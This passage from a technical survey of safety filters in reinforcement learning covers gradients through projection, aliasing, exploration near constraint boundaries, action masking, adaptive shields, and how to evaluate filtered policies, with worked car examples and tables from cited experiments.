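The formula assumes that the binding limits are independent and that the projection varies smoothly. It leaves out states where the proposal lies exactly on the limit, assuming they have probability zero, but learning can lead to them. In the example, the best $\theta$ lies exactly on the cap. The slope of the average cost jumps there from $-1$ to $1$, so a learner with a fixed step size keeps crossing back and forth over the cap. Shrinking the step size lets it settle.

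Learning is also slow when the policy proposes actions far outside a curved safe set. For example, if the safe actions form a disc of radius 1, projection moves a proposal at distance 4 from the centre to the edge. A sideways change of 0.1 in the proposal then moves the executed action by only 0.025.

**Random policies.** A random policy draws a proposal $a$, and the filter projects it. Many proposals land on the same boundary point, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density and the usual gradient formula is not defined for them. Gros and colleagues show that the following combination is unbiased:

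$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; A(s,\phi(s,a))\big].$$

The logarithm uses the proposal, and the advantage uses the executed action.

For example, suppose the proposal follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the filter caps it at 1, and the reward equals the executed action. Raising the mean slightly raises every proposal, but only the uncapped half affect the reward, so the true gradient is 0.5, exactly what the formula gives. If the logarithm also uses the executed action, the result is 0.34, about a third too low.

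The proof approximates the projection by a smooth invertible function. A shorter argument needs no projection and treats the filter as part of the environment. The formula is then the ordinary policy gradient for the filtered MDP, whose actions are the proposals, so it holds for any fixed filter, including an emergency brake.

Gros and colleagues tried the method on a simulated noisy system that had to stay inside a disc. The policy improved during training, but they did not compare the method with an uncorrected gradient.

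**Filter in the environment or in the policy.** Since the formula for random policies is the same under both descriptions, it should not matter where the software places the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learn the value of states only. These algorithms estimate the advantage from rewards and state values:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big(r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big),$$

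where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The executed actions, states and rewards are the same in both designs, and no term in the sum contains the action itself. If training starts from the same parameters, every update is therefore identical, and both designs reach the same policy.

The proof covers plain policy gradient algorithms. The same reasoning seems to extend to PPO, provided it compares the old and new policies on the actions they propose, but Markgraf and colleagues do not analyze PPO or SAC.

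Algorithms with deterministic policies usually learn the value of each action, and then the two designs differ. With the filter in the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals. With the filter in the policy, it learns the value of executed actions, and the learner multiplies by $M$. If both critics were exact, they would satisfy

$$Q_{\text{env}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{pol}}(s,\phi(s,a)),$$

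and the chain rule would give the same gradient. Learned critics contain errors, which enter the two gradients differently, so the designs can end at different local optima.

Both designs lose gradient information through aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues show that an exact critic of proposals is flat in the directions that projection cancels. When the filter is part of the policy, $M$ removes those directions from the gradient.

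At a corner of the safe action set, the gradient can be zero. Suppose $u_1$ and $u_2$ can each be at most 1, and the agent proposes $(2,2)$. The filter executes $(1,1)$, and small changes to the proposal don't change the executed action. The gradient is therefore zero even if $(0,1)$ would earn much more, and an algorithm that converges to a point with zero gradient can stop here. A Gaussian policy centered on $(2,2)$ with a standard deviation of 1 proposes $u_1 < 1$ about 16% of the time, so it can find the improvement.

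Errors in the critic can also help. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an inexact critic of proposals may not be flat, whereas the loss through $M$ occurs at every update. This is a reason to expect more trouble when the filter is part of the policy.

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared correction from the reward. When the filter is part of the policy, this penalty cannot restore the directions that $M$ removes. Some methods instead add the squared correction to the policy's training loss, which pulls the proposal $(2,2)$ back towards $(1,1)$. This term has no effect once the proposal reaches the boundary, even if the best action lies further inside.

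Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalties for each proposed action. Its gradient does not pass through the filter. Because the critic counts later corrections, it can also move the policy into the interior.

### Filters that change during training

All the convergence results so far assume a fixed filter. In practice, engineers may enlarge the permitted set as they learn more about the system, or train the filter together with the policy. Whether learning still converges depends mainly on whether the filter eventually settles.

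With finitely many states and actions, a permitted set that only grows can change only finitely many times. After the last change, the learner faces a fixed MDP. Q-learning then converges from whatever estimates it has, provided it keeps covering all actions and does not reuse proposals recorded under an older filter. The early step sizes don't matter because the remaining ones still sum to infinity. Softmax policy gradient with exact gradients also converges, because its convergence theorem holds for any initial logits.

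In a continuous model, the filter may keep changing by ever smaller amounts. Suppose the learner applies the Bellman operator of the current filter at each step $k$. Let $D_k$ be the largest error in its values compared with the optimum of the final filter, and let $e_k$ be the largest effect that the remaining difference between the filters has on the one-step look-ahead. Then

$$D_{k+1} \le \gamma D_k + e_k.$$

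If $e_k$ shrinks to zero, so does the error. If the filter never converges and $e_k$ stays as high as 0.1, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error can remain as large as $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$.

The values converge to the optimal values under the final filter. These equal the constrained optimum only if the final filter permits the safe actions that an optimal safe policy takes.

Convergence can also become very slow when the filter changes during training, because the policy may have almost stopped proposing actions that the filter later permits. Suppose a good action earns 1 and a middling one earns 0.5. If the early filter replaces the good action with a stop, which earns 0, the agent learns to choose the middling action. When the filter later permits the good action, the agent may almost never propose it and so be slow to learn that it earns more.

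The gradient for the good action is proportional to how often the agent proposes it. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, an agent that still proposes it 1% of the time needs about 1,100 updates to reach 50%. An agent at 0.1% needs about 10,000. An engineer who expects to relax the filter can avoid this delay by keeping the policy fairly random until then.

**Filters that depend on the policy.** Gatekeeper and the multi-step predictive filter simulate the policy, so they change with every policy update. Gros and colleagues' unbiased gradient for random policies extends to predictive filters only if the objective that the filter minimises while planning does not depend on the policy's parameters. For deterministic policies, they give a version with extra terms that account for this dependence.

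A filter that learns raises a similar problem. The FAITH method of Zhang and colleagues keeps its filter fixed during each policy update, so each update improves the policy in one well-defined process. But the filter may change before the next update, which changes the process, and an improvement in one process need not be an improvement in another. So the filter must again settle for the whole sequence of updates to converge.

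**Training the filter's parameters with the policy.** Chen and colleagues avoid the moving target by training the controller and its filter as one set of parameters, keeping only the barrier function fixed. They compute each gradient by simulating the filtered system, so it accounts for changes to the controller and the filter.

Their guarantee that the controller would stay stable without the filter requires training to start from such a controller. The convergence result depends on the error in the estimated gradient. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such error, $L$ a limit on how fast the true gradient changes, and $G$ the difference between the initial cost and a lower bound on the cost. After at least

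$$\frac{L\,G}{4\epsilon^2}$$

updates, training has reached at least one set of parameters that the next update would move by no more than $4\epsilon/L$.

With $L = 10$, $G = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this takes 1,250 updates and gives a distance of 0.04. Halving the gradient error halves the distance but quadruples the number of updates in the bound.

If the exact update would leave a set of parameters unchanged, those parameters satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum. They may be only a local optimum. The bound also does not show which updates came close, so the last controller may not be the best one.

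The proof assumes that the gradient of the cost changes smoothly with the parameters. Chen and colleagues consider this a standard assumption that holds if the parameters stay in a bounded region. The assumption is less obvious for a filtered system, because the executed action switches between two formulas where the filter starts to intervene, and its derivative jumps there. Averaging over many starting positions may smooth out these jumps, but the proof does not show this.

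The method also needs a model of the system to simulate, and the stability guarantee covers only linear systems with linear controllers. A reinforcement learning agent with a neural network policy and unknown dynamics has no such model and is not covered by the guarantee.

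## Exploring near the safety boundary

An agent finds the best action by trying different ones, but behind a filter it sees the results of permitted actions only. The filter permits fewer actions as the system nears the edge of the safe set, and the best safe behaviour is often near that edge. For example, a car that has to reach a wall quickly without hitting it brakes as late as it can.

### How the choice narrows

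For the car, the limit follows from its braking distance. At a speed of 4 metres per second, the safe accelerations are:

| Distance to the wall (m) | Highest safe acceleration | Safe share of the range from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 4/3 | 83% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −1 | 25% |
| 2 | −2 | A single action |

At 2 metres every proposal leads to full braking, so the agent has nothing to learn there. It can improve only in earlier states, where the filter already changes many of its proposals. If the agent proposes accelerations uniformly at random, the filter changes 17% of them at 10 metres and 75% at 4 metres.

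### Noise that the filter removes

Agents with continuous actions usually explore by drawing each proposal from a normal distribution around a mean that the policy computes. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 and the highest safe action is 1, as it is for the car at 9 metres and 4 metres per second. With projection, every proposal above 1 becomes exactly 1:

| Mean proposal | Executed exactly at the limit | Standard deviation of executed actions | Executed actions below 0.5 |
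|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 0.21 | 9% |
| 1.3 | 84% | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| 1.9 | 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.00015% |

The proposals vary equally in all three rows, so an engineer who monitors the policy's standard deviation or entropy would conclude that the agent explores as much in the last row as in the first. But in the last row, only about one step in 740 differs from the others.

Convergence proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action. A normal distribution meets this condition in theory, since every interval of safe actions has a nonzero probability. In practice, an agent whose mean action is 0.9 needs about 1,100 visits to the state to collect 100 executed actions below 0.5. With a mean of 1.3 it needs 26,000, and with a mean of 1.9 about 65 million.

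Moving nearly every proposed action to the safety limit does no harm if the limit is the best safe action. If the best action is inside the limit, such as 0.5, the agent may never find it. A critic trained on executed actions has nearly all its data at a single point, so it cannot estimate a slope. A critic trained on proposed actions has data on a wide range of actions, but nearly all of them have the same result because the filter maps them to the same executed action.

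The usual remedy for aliasing, a penalty on the squared correction, also helps exploration. With a mean of 1.9 and a penalty weight of 1, the expected penalty falls at a rate of 1.8 per unit decrease in the mean. The penalty therefore moves the mean back towards the limit, where the noise again produces different executed actions.

### Rewards that a cautious filter hides

If the filter is stricter than necessary, the agent cannot discover rewards in the safe states that the filter blocks. Suppose the filter treats the wall as 2 metres closer than it is, and the only reward is 1 per second for a car at a charger within 1 metre of the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car that stays at the charger gets a return of 10, but every episode with this filter returns 0.

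The learner's value estimates all settle at 0, which is correct for the filtered MDP. Training produces no violations and a flat learning curve, just as it would if there were no charger. The only sign that the filter is blocking the charger is that it keeps intervening 2 metres from the wall. Penalizing corrections removes this sign too, because the agent learns to avoid that area.

Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive safety filter available. With the exact filter, even a car that accelerates at random eventually drives up to the wall without crashing and finds the charger.

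### What filtering saves

Without a filter, the same random car would often hit the wall first and end its episode. When the reward comes late, an early failure keeps the agent from reaching it. Suppose a task gives its reward only after 20 steps along an edge, and an untrained agent proposes an unsafe action with probability 0.1 at each step. Then 12% of unfiltered episodes reach the reward, while all the filtered ones do. Much of the unfiltered agent's data also comes from states where failure is already certain.

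*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the savings on a small quadrotor. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. At each of 250 steps, it earned a reward of at most 1 for staying close to the path. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the path, so the best safe flight ran along the boundary in places.

The agents trained with PPO, with three changes to the training. A predictive filter corrected unsafe proposals, the reward included a penalty proportional to the squared correction, and every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The table compares agents trained with all three changes to agents trained with none. Each column covers five random seeds and 100 starting states, and all the policies flew behind the filter in the evaluation.

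| Measure | No changes | No changes, penalty of 0.1 per violation | All changes, correction weight 1 | All changes, correction weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 202.4 ± 13.4 |
| Training steps that broke a constraint | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Rate of change of the input | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 12.6 ms |

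The filter nearly eliminated violations in training. The remaining 0.22% arose because the filter could relax its constraints slightly so that it always found a plan. The filtered agent's return was only 2% higher than that of the best unfiltered agent, well within the spread.

The filtered agents also learned from less data. Agents with filtering and safe starts passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than plain PPO, and reached 80% of their final return ten times sooner. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so in a fast simulator the filtered agents needed about twice as much computing time to pass 200.

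The filter adds relatively little to the time per step when the environment itself is slow. For tests on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained in a more detailed simulator, where the filter raised the time per step only from 14.4 to 16.4 ms. Over five real flights, the return was 316.1 for the filtered agent with weight 1, 311.7 for an agent trained with a penalty of 1 per violation, and 263.5 for plain PPO. The maximum was 375.

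Violations in that training fell from 47.7% of steps to 6.3%, a much smaller drop than in the first simulation. The simulator added random variations and noise, and the researchers had set the filter's error bound at 0.0515, well below the largest error they measured, 0.1267.

A heavy correction penalty carries the opposite danger. With a weight of 100, the drone flew most smoothly but earned about as much reward as plain PPO. This fits the earlier point that a random policy can avoid corrections only by staying away from the boundary.

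### Sampling inside the safe set

One remedy is to have the agent sample only from safe actions. This is called action masking in work on finite action sets. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) extends it to continuous actions in three ways.

**Ray mask.** This mask shrinks the whole action range into the safe set. Let $c$ be the centre of the safe set. The executed action is

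$$u = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range, in the direction of $a$.

For the car at 6 metres and 4 metres per second, the safe accelerations run from −2 to 0, so the midpoint is $c = -1$. A proposal of 2 becomes 0, and a proposal of 0.5 becomes −0.5. Different proposals lead to different actions as long as the safe set has some width. If the proposals vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the actions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and do not all land on the limit.

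The mask also changes safe proposals, turning 0 into −0.67, so it is not a least-restrictive filter. But it can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, and the proof that the two optima are equal requires only this.

**Generator mask.** This mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments around a centre. The agent chooses a coefficient between −1 and 1 for each segment. The car has a single coefficient $\beta$, and its executed acceleration is $-1 + \beta$. If there are more segments than action dimensions, several combinations of coefficients give the same action, so aliasing occurs again.

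**Distributional mask.** This mask cuts off the part of the normal distribution that lies outside the safe set and rescales the rest.

The experiments used PPO with ten random seeds per method. They included an agent behind a filter that replaced each forbidden proposal with a random permitted action. The table gives mean returns per episode:

| Task | Permitted share of actions | PPO alone | Random replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
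|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Stabilising a drone in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Stabilising a drone in space | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Two-legged walking with limited power | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | Not run |

Random replacement and the masks permit the same actions, so the differences in their results come from learning. The masks did much better than random replacement on the first and last tasks and about equally well with the drones. Stolz and colleagues conclude from the first three tasks that masking seems to beat replacement when the share of permitted actions is not too small. The walking task does not fit this pattern, although its limit concerns battery power and is the same in every state.

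In the walking task, PPO alone learned nothing useful because more than 92% of the action range breaks the power limit and each violation ended the episode. PPO without any power limit earned slightly more reward than PPO with the ray mask, but it almost always used forbidden actions.

The generator mask probably earned a lower return on that task because it used 36 coefficients for six actions. With 12 coefficients, it did better than the ray mask in early trials.

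The ray mask needs a convex safe set whose centre and edges the software can compute. Training on the walking task was 2.7 times slower with the ray mask and 1.6 times slower with the generator mask. It was about 170 times slower with the distributional mask, so the researchers left that mask out.

### Truncated distributions and their cost

Truncation keeps more variety than projection when the mean lies beyond the limit. For the earlier example with a limit of 1:

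| Mean proposal | Standard deviation with projection | Standard deviation with truncation | Average draws until one is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 6.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 741 |

The last column shows how much computation the simplest sampling method needs. This method draws proposals until one is safe. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) limit the number of draws and then switch to a random walk inside the safe set. The walk is slower per sample, but its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of action dimensions if the set is not too elongated.

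The learning update must also use the truncated probabilities. PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and limits how far this ratio can move. Suppose the mean falls from 1.3 to 1.2, and the agent executed the action 0.9. This action becomes 48% more likely under the original normal distributions but 7% less likely under the truncated ones, because more of the new distribution lies within the limit, so it is scaled up less.

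The 2024 experiments used the original probabilities, which Stolz and colleagues suggest may explain the slightly slower learning with the distributional mask. In the 2025 paper, they report significantly better performance on three benchmark tasks with accurate values.

Those values are easy to compute exactly only when each action has its own fixed range. For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues use the largest box inside the set and the smallest box around it. They average the two results, with a weight of $1 - 1/2^d$ on the inner box for $d$ action dimensions.

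For a disc of radius 1 and a standard normal distribution around its centre, the inner box holds 27% of the probability and the outer box 47%. Their weighted average is 32%, while the disc holds 39%. The approximation is rough even in this simple case, but it is easy to differentiate.

### Starting episodes near the boundary

Another remedy changes where episodes begin rather than the actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues drew starting states at random from the permitted region and kept only those from which the filter could find a safe plan. Of their three changes, they credit this one with significantly improving both learning speed and final return.

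Suppose an engineer does the same for the car, with distances of up to 12 metres and speeds of up to 6 metres per second. About 14% of these states lie outside the safe set, and the filter rejects them. In about 65% of the rest, the filter already limits the car's acceleration. The agent therefore gets plenty of practice near the boundary, even if its current policy would never drive there.

Starting near the boundary requires a simulator that can start in any state, since a real car has to be driven into a state such as 7 metres from a wall at 6 metres per second. Frequent starts there can also make a small neural network fit those states well but fit others that matter more in use less accurately. The agent can start only where the filter finds a plan, so this method does not uncover rewards like the charger's.

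### Widening the filter as evidence accumulates

Masks and new starting states help an agent make better use of the permitted set, but the agent can learn what lies outside that set only if the filter widens. A filter that relies on a learned model can widen as the model improves, but improving the model requires data from actions that the filter blocks.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in finite models. The method is given which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. While a Q-learning agent acts, the software counts transitions, estimates an interval for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

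The shield permits an action if the estimated chance of failure within 100 steps is at most 5%, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If no action qualifies, it permits any action within one percentage point of the safest.

A robust shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, so it blocks actions it has too little data on as well as those known to be dangerous. Suppose an action truly fails 1% of the time. Bringing the upper end of its interval down to 5% takes about 2,400 trials, using Hoeffding's inequality (a standard statistical bound) with an error probability of 0.001. An agent that explores only inside the shield may never run those trials.

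Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5% of steps, it picks a random action from the full set. If there are four actions, it picks each one this way in 1.25% of visits to a state, so 2,400 trials of one action take about 190,000 visits.

Their default estimator uses a different rule that narrows intervals faster. Starting from an upper limit of 1, it would permit the action after about 240 trials, but its intervals have no statistical guarantee.

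When agents explore outside the shield, 99.4% of 100-step episodes contain at least one step that the shield does not check, so the 5% threshold does not limit the risk during training. In most of the five test environments, though, these agents had about as many violations in training as agents with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

Exploring only inside the shield made no significant difference to the reward in some environments. In two others, it kept agents from finding better routes around a predator (for an ant) and between checkpoints near a gravity well.

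The timing of the updates had a large effect. The table shows the final reward and the chance that the final policy produces an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 runs:

| Episodes between updates | Predator | Gravity well | Field with sinkholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74, 9.7% | −2.32, 0.0% | 78.71, 5.4% |
| 500 | −10.46, 11.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 84.78, 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.27, 4.5% | 8.27, 3.9% | 57.05, 3.6% |
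| 2,000 | 6.06, 4.0% | 12.92, 8.2% | 57.93, 3.6% |

Waiting longer between shield updates helped near the predator and the gravity well. A likely reason is that the first shield has no data, so it rates all actions about equally unsafe and permits most of them. Delaying the first update gives the agent more time to explore freely. In the field with sinkholes, the agent earned more reward with frequent updates.

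Near the gravity well, the shield with true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield with the default delay of 1,000 episodes earned less than half that at a similar risk. An agent without a shield earned 30.35 but failed in 99.2% of episodes.

Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In an aircraft collision task, agents with robust shields settled on the first tolerable route they found. Because they had tried it often, its probability intervals were narrow, and it looked safer than rarely visited routes, some of which may have been better. Shields that used the best-case probabilities in the intervals let the agents try those other routes.

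Brorholt's models estimate each transition probability separately, so trying one action gives no information about the others. A model that generalises can use data from just inside the permitted set to learn about actions just outside it. Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), uses such a model.

Dyna-SAuR trains several neural networks to predict the next state and treats predictions as uncertain where the networks disagree. It then trains a filter in simulation to avoid both failure and uncertain regions. The agent learns behind this filter and collects new data, which expands the region where the networks agree, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Each round trains both the filter and the agent from scratch.

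The filter limits actions with a straight boundary defined by a vector $u$, whose length is between 0 and 1. With a single action, such as the car's acceleration, that length is the share of the range that the filter blocks. At 4 metres per second, it would be 1/6 at 10 metres, 1/2 at 6 metres and 3/4 at 4 metres.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and certain region, a large penalty for leaving it, and a small penalty for the length of $u$. The small penalty discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary.

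Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and on a simulated walker. They report at least a hundredfold fewer failures during training than with established safe learning methods, and equal or better performance. The method needs some initial data from the real system, and its safety depends on the model being accurate wherever the networks agree. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the filter would allow exploration there too early. If a reward lies beyond a region where their predictions stay uncertain, the filter keeps the agent from reaching it.

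## Evaluating the trained policy with and without its filter

Return alone is a poor test of a policy trained behind a filter because it doesn't show what the policy would do without the filter or how much better a safe policy could do.

Take three cars that start 10 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second. Each earns 1 for every metre it covers up to the wall, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The filter is the exact one, with projection. The agents propose different things:

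| What the agent proposes | Return with filter | Return without filter | Steps corrected before the car stops | What happens without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle at every step | 9.41 | 9.60 | All 4 | Hits the wall at 8 metres per second |
| Accelerate by 4/3, then brake fully | 9.41 | 9.41 | None | Stops at the wall |
| Brake by 2/3 every second | 8.76 | 8.76 | None | Stops at the wall |

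With the filter on, the full-throttle agent reaches the constrained optimum of 9.41, because projection turns its proposals into the best safe plan. An engineer who looks only at this return can't distinguish it from the agent that learned to brake. Without the filter, it gets a higher return because it covers the 10 metres sooner, so an engineer who looks only at return would prefer to remove the filter.

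### Return and violations

If the filter will stay in place, the return with the filter on is the one that matters. It should be measured using the policy as it will run after training, because exploration noise can make the return during training differ from the return in use.

Violations with the filter on are evidence about the filter. If an episode starts inside the safe set and still ends in failure, the filter has permitted an unsafe action. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, because a system that fails in 0.3% of episodes has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a failure. Testing can therefore show that a system sometimes fails, but showing that it never fails requires a proof about the filter.

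Violations that occur with the filter off are evidence about the policy. The engineer should run the policy without its filter in a simulator and report the share of episodes with a failure alongside the return, since failures can raise the return.

### How often and how far the filter intervenes

Interventions allow an engineer to estimate the risk of removing the filter without removing it. Suppose the filter permits only safe actions and leaves permitted proposals unchanged. Run the policy twice from the same start with the same random numbers, once with the filter and once without. The two runs are identical until the filter first intervenes. If it never intervenes, the unfiltered run is also safe. Hence

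$$\Pr[\text{failure without the filter}] \le \Pr[\text{at least one intervention with the filter}],$$

where both probabilities refer to episodes of the same length. If the filter intervenes in 3% of episodes, at most 3% of unfiltered episodes end in failure.

The share of steps with an intervention can look much more reassuring than the share of episodes with one. If the filter has an independent 0.1% chance of correcting each step, about 10% of 100-step episodes contain at least one correction.

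The size of the corrections helps to explain why the filter makes them. Suppose the best safe action is exactly at the limit and an agent proposes it with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The filter then corrects half of the proposals, by 0.08 on average. The full-throttle agent needs corrections of up to 4. Both agents trigger the filter often, but only the full-throttle agent has failed to learn where the limit is.

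Few interventions don't imply a good policy. The car that brakes gently never triggers the filter and earns 7% less than the constrained optimum.

### Return as the filter is loosened

To find out whether a filter reduces return, an engineer can loosen it in stages and train a new agent at each stage. Rerunning the old agent isn't enough, because an agent that learned to stay within the strict limits will not take the newly allowed actions.

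For the car, suppose the filter places the wall at a distance that may be wrong. If each new agent learns the best policy its filter permits, the results from $(10, 4)$ are:

| Where the filter places the wall | Return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres too close | 7.61 | Stops 2 metres short |
| 1 metre too close | 8.51 | Stops 1 metre short |
| Correct position | 9.41 | Stops at the wall |
| 1 metre too far | 9.51 | Hits the wall at 1.7 metres per second |
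| 2 metres too far | 9.60 | Hits the wall at 2 metres per second |

Loosening the filter by a metre adds 0.90 to the return while the filter still blocks safe actions, and 0.09 after that. The change in slope marks the correct position here, but in another task unsafe actions might give high rewards, and the return would keep rising steeply. Violations are a more reliable sign. If loosening the filter raises the return without causing violations, the stricter filter was probably blocking valuable safe actions.

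A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the filter may no longer be reducing performance, or the learner may have failed to use the additional actions.

### The gap to the constrained optimum

On a small problem, the engineer can compute the safe set and the constrained optimum exactly and compare the agent with them. The gap then has two parts:

$$V^*_{\text{safe}} - V^{\pi}_\phi = \big(V^*_{\text{safe}} - V^*_\phi\big) + \big(V^*_\phi - V^{\pi}_\phi\big).$$

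The difference $V^*_{\text{safe}} - V^*_\phi$ is the loss due to the filter, and $V^*_\phi - V^{\pi}_\phi$ is the loss due to incomplete learning. Suppose an agent earns 8.0 behind the filter that places the wall 1 metre too close. It falls 1.41 short of the best safe policy, with 0.90 due to the filter and 0.51 due to incomplete learning. Longer training could recover at most 0.51.

If the filter permits unsafe actions, its part of the gap can be negative and mask a loss in learning, so the gap is only meaningful when reported with the violations.

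*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses such a problem to test a method without a filter at run time. A point moves along a line towards position 14, and its position must not exceed 15. A neural network maps each state to a plan of 20 accelerations, and the controller executes the start of the plan before planning again. Cao and Borrelli could compute the best safe plan for each of the 2,000 training states, but they did not train the network on these plans.

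They compared two ways of teaching the network to be safe. One adds a weighted penalty for the distance between the network's plan and the nearest safe plan. The other alternates each step that improves performance with several steps that pull the network's plans towards the nearest safe ones. The table gives averages over three random seeds:

| Training method | Distance from the best safe plan | Episodes that left the permitted range |
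|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 4.24 | 58% |
| Penalty with weight 10 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Penalty with weight 100 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Penalty with weight 1,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Alternating steps, largest number of safety steps | 0.14 | 0% |

The network closest to the best safe plan still left the permitted range in a tenth of its episodes, so being close to that plan doesn't make a policy safe.

A result on a small problem may also not hold for a slightly different one. When the network produced a single acceleration instead of a plan, only 1.5% of the states needed a correction, and additional safety steps no longer brought the network closer to the optimum.

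### The robot car in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues ran their robot-car experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. The car has two driven wheels, and the agent sets the torque on each. They chose two tasks:

- **Goal.** The car earns reward for getting closer to a fixed target and a bonus for reaching it. The target is inside a square wall with four pillars. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation.
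- **Circle.** The car earns more the closer it stays to a circle and the faster it drives along it. Crossing the surrounding square wall is a violation.

The experiments compared four kinds of agent, each trained with five random seeds. Two used SAC behind a filter. A third used SAC without one, and a violation ended its episode, so it lost all later reward. The fourth used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

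Both filters use the same fallback policy, which was trained for 2 million steps. The rollout filter simulates up to 100 steps of that policy. The value filter intervenes when a neural network's safety estimate crosses a threshold.

The comparison covers the first 100,000 steps of training on Goal and 150,000 on Circle:

| Result | Rollout filter | Value filter | SAC without filter | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
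| Violations on Goal | None | Fewer than the unfiltered methods | Second most | Most |
| Violations on Circle | None | Fewer than the unfiltered methods | Most | Second most |
| Return on Goal | High | Nearly the same | About the same | Much lower |
| Return on Circle | Highest | Lower | About the same as the value filter | Almost none |

CPO needed much more training, but with it, its return on Goal caught up with the others. On Circle, its return matched those of the value filter and unfiltered SAC but not that of the rollout filter.

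No violations occurred behind the rollout filter, which supports the claim that an agent can learn safely from its first step. However, the count covers only the training of the task policy. It leaves out any failures during the fallback's 2 million steps, which are 20 times the training on Goal. The rollout filter also needs a simulator that predicts the car accurately, which is easy when the car itself is simulated and harder when it is real.

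The evidence for optimality is weaker. Oh and colleagues argue that the filtered agents support the theorem because they matched or exceeded the baselines. But neither filter is the perfect one the theorem assumes, and Oh and colleagues did not compute the constrained optimum for either task.

The baselines' returns can't stand in for the best safe return. The unfiltered agent could in principle learn any safe policy, including whatever the filtered agent executes, so the best return available to it is at least as high. But on Circle it earned less than the agent behind the rollout filter, so it had not reached its own optimum. The filtered agents may not have reached theirs either.

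The lower return behind the value filter on Circle may be because the filter blocked useful safe actions or because the agent learned less from the same number of steps. Training agents at several thresholds would help to separate these explanations. Oh and colleagues ran the value filter at a range of thresholds but report only the ones they selected, 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. They chose these for high return and few violations, the same measures they compare, so the comparison slightly favours the value filter.

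The comparison with CPO has another weakness. The paper states that all methods had the same model capacity, but according to its appendix, the CPO policy had two layers of 64 units and the SAC networks had two layers of 256.

The paper reports no test with the filter switched off. Such a test would show how much the agents relied on the filter, though it wouldn't be evidence for or against the theorem.

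### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues varied where the filter was placed and kept the set of permitted actions the same. They tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point robot past three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. In the last task, the agent has to keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 degrees while keeping the electricity bill low.

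They used A2C and twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which learns a deterministic policy. For each design they trained seven agents and tested them with the filter on.

The table gives the mean returns for TD3, where numbers closer to zero are better. The remedies for action aliasing each have a weight, and the table shows the best result among four weights:

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in environment, penalty in reward | Filter in policy | Filter in policy, loss on corrections | Filter in policy, penalty critic |
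|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
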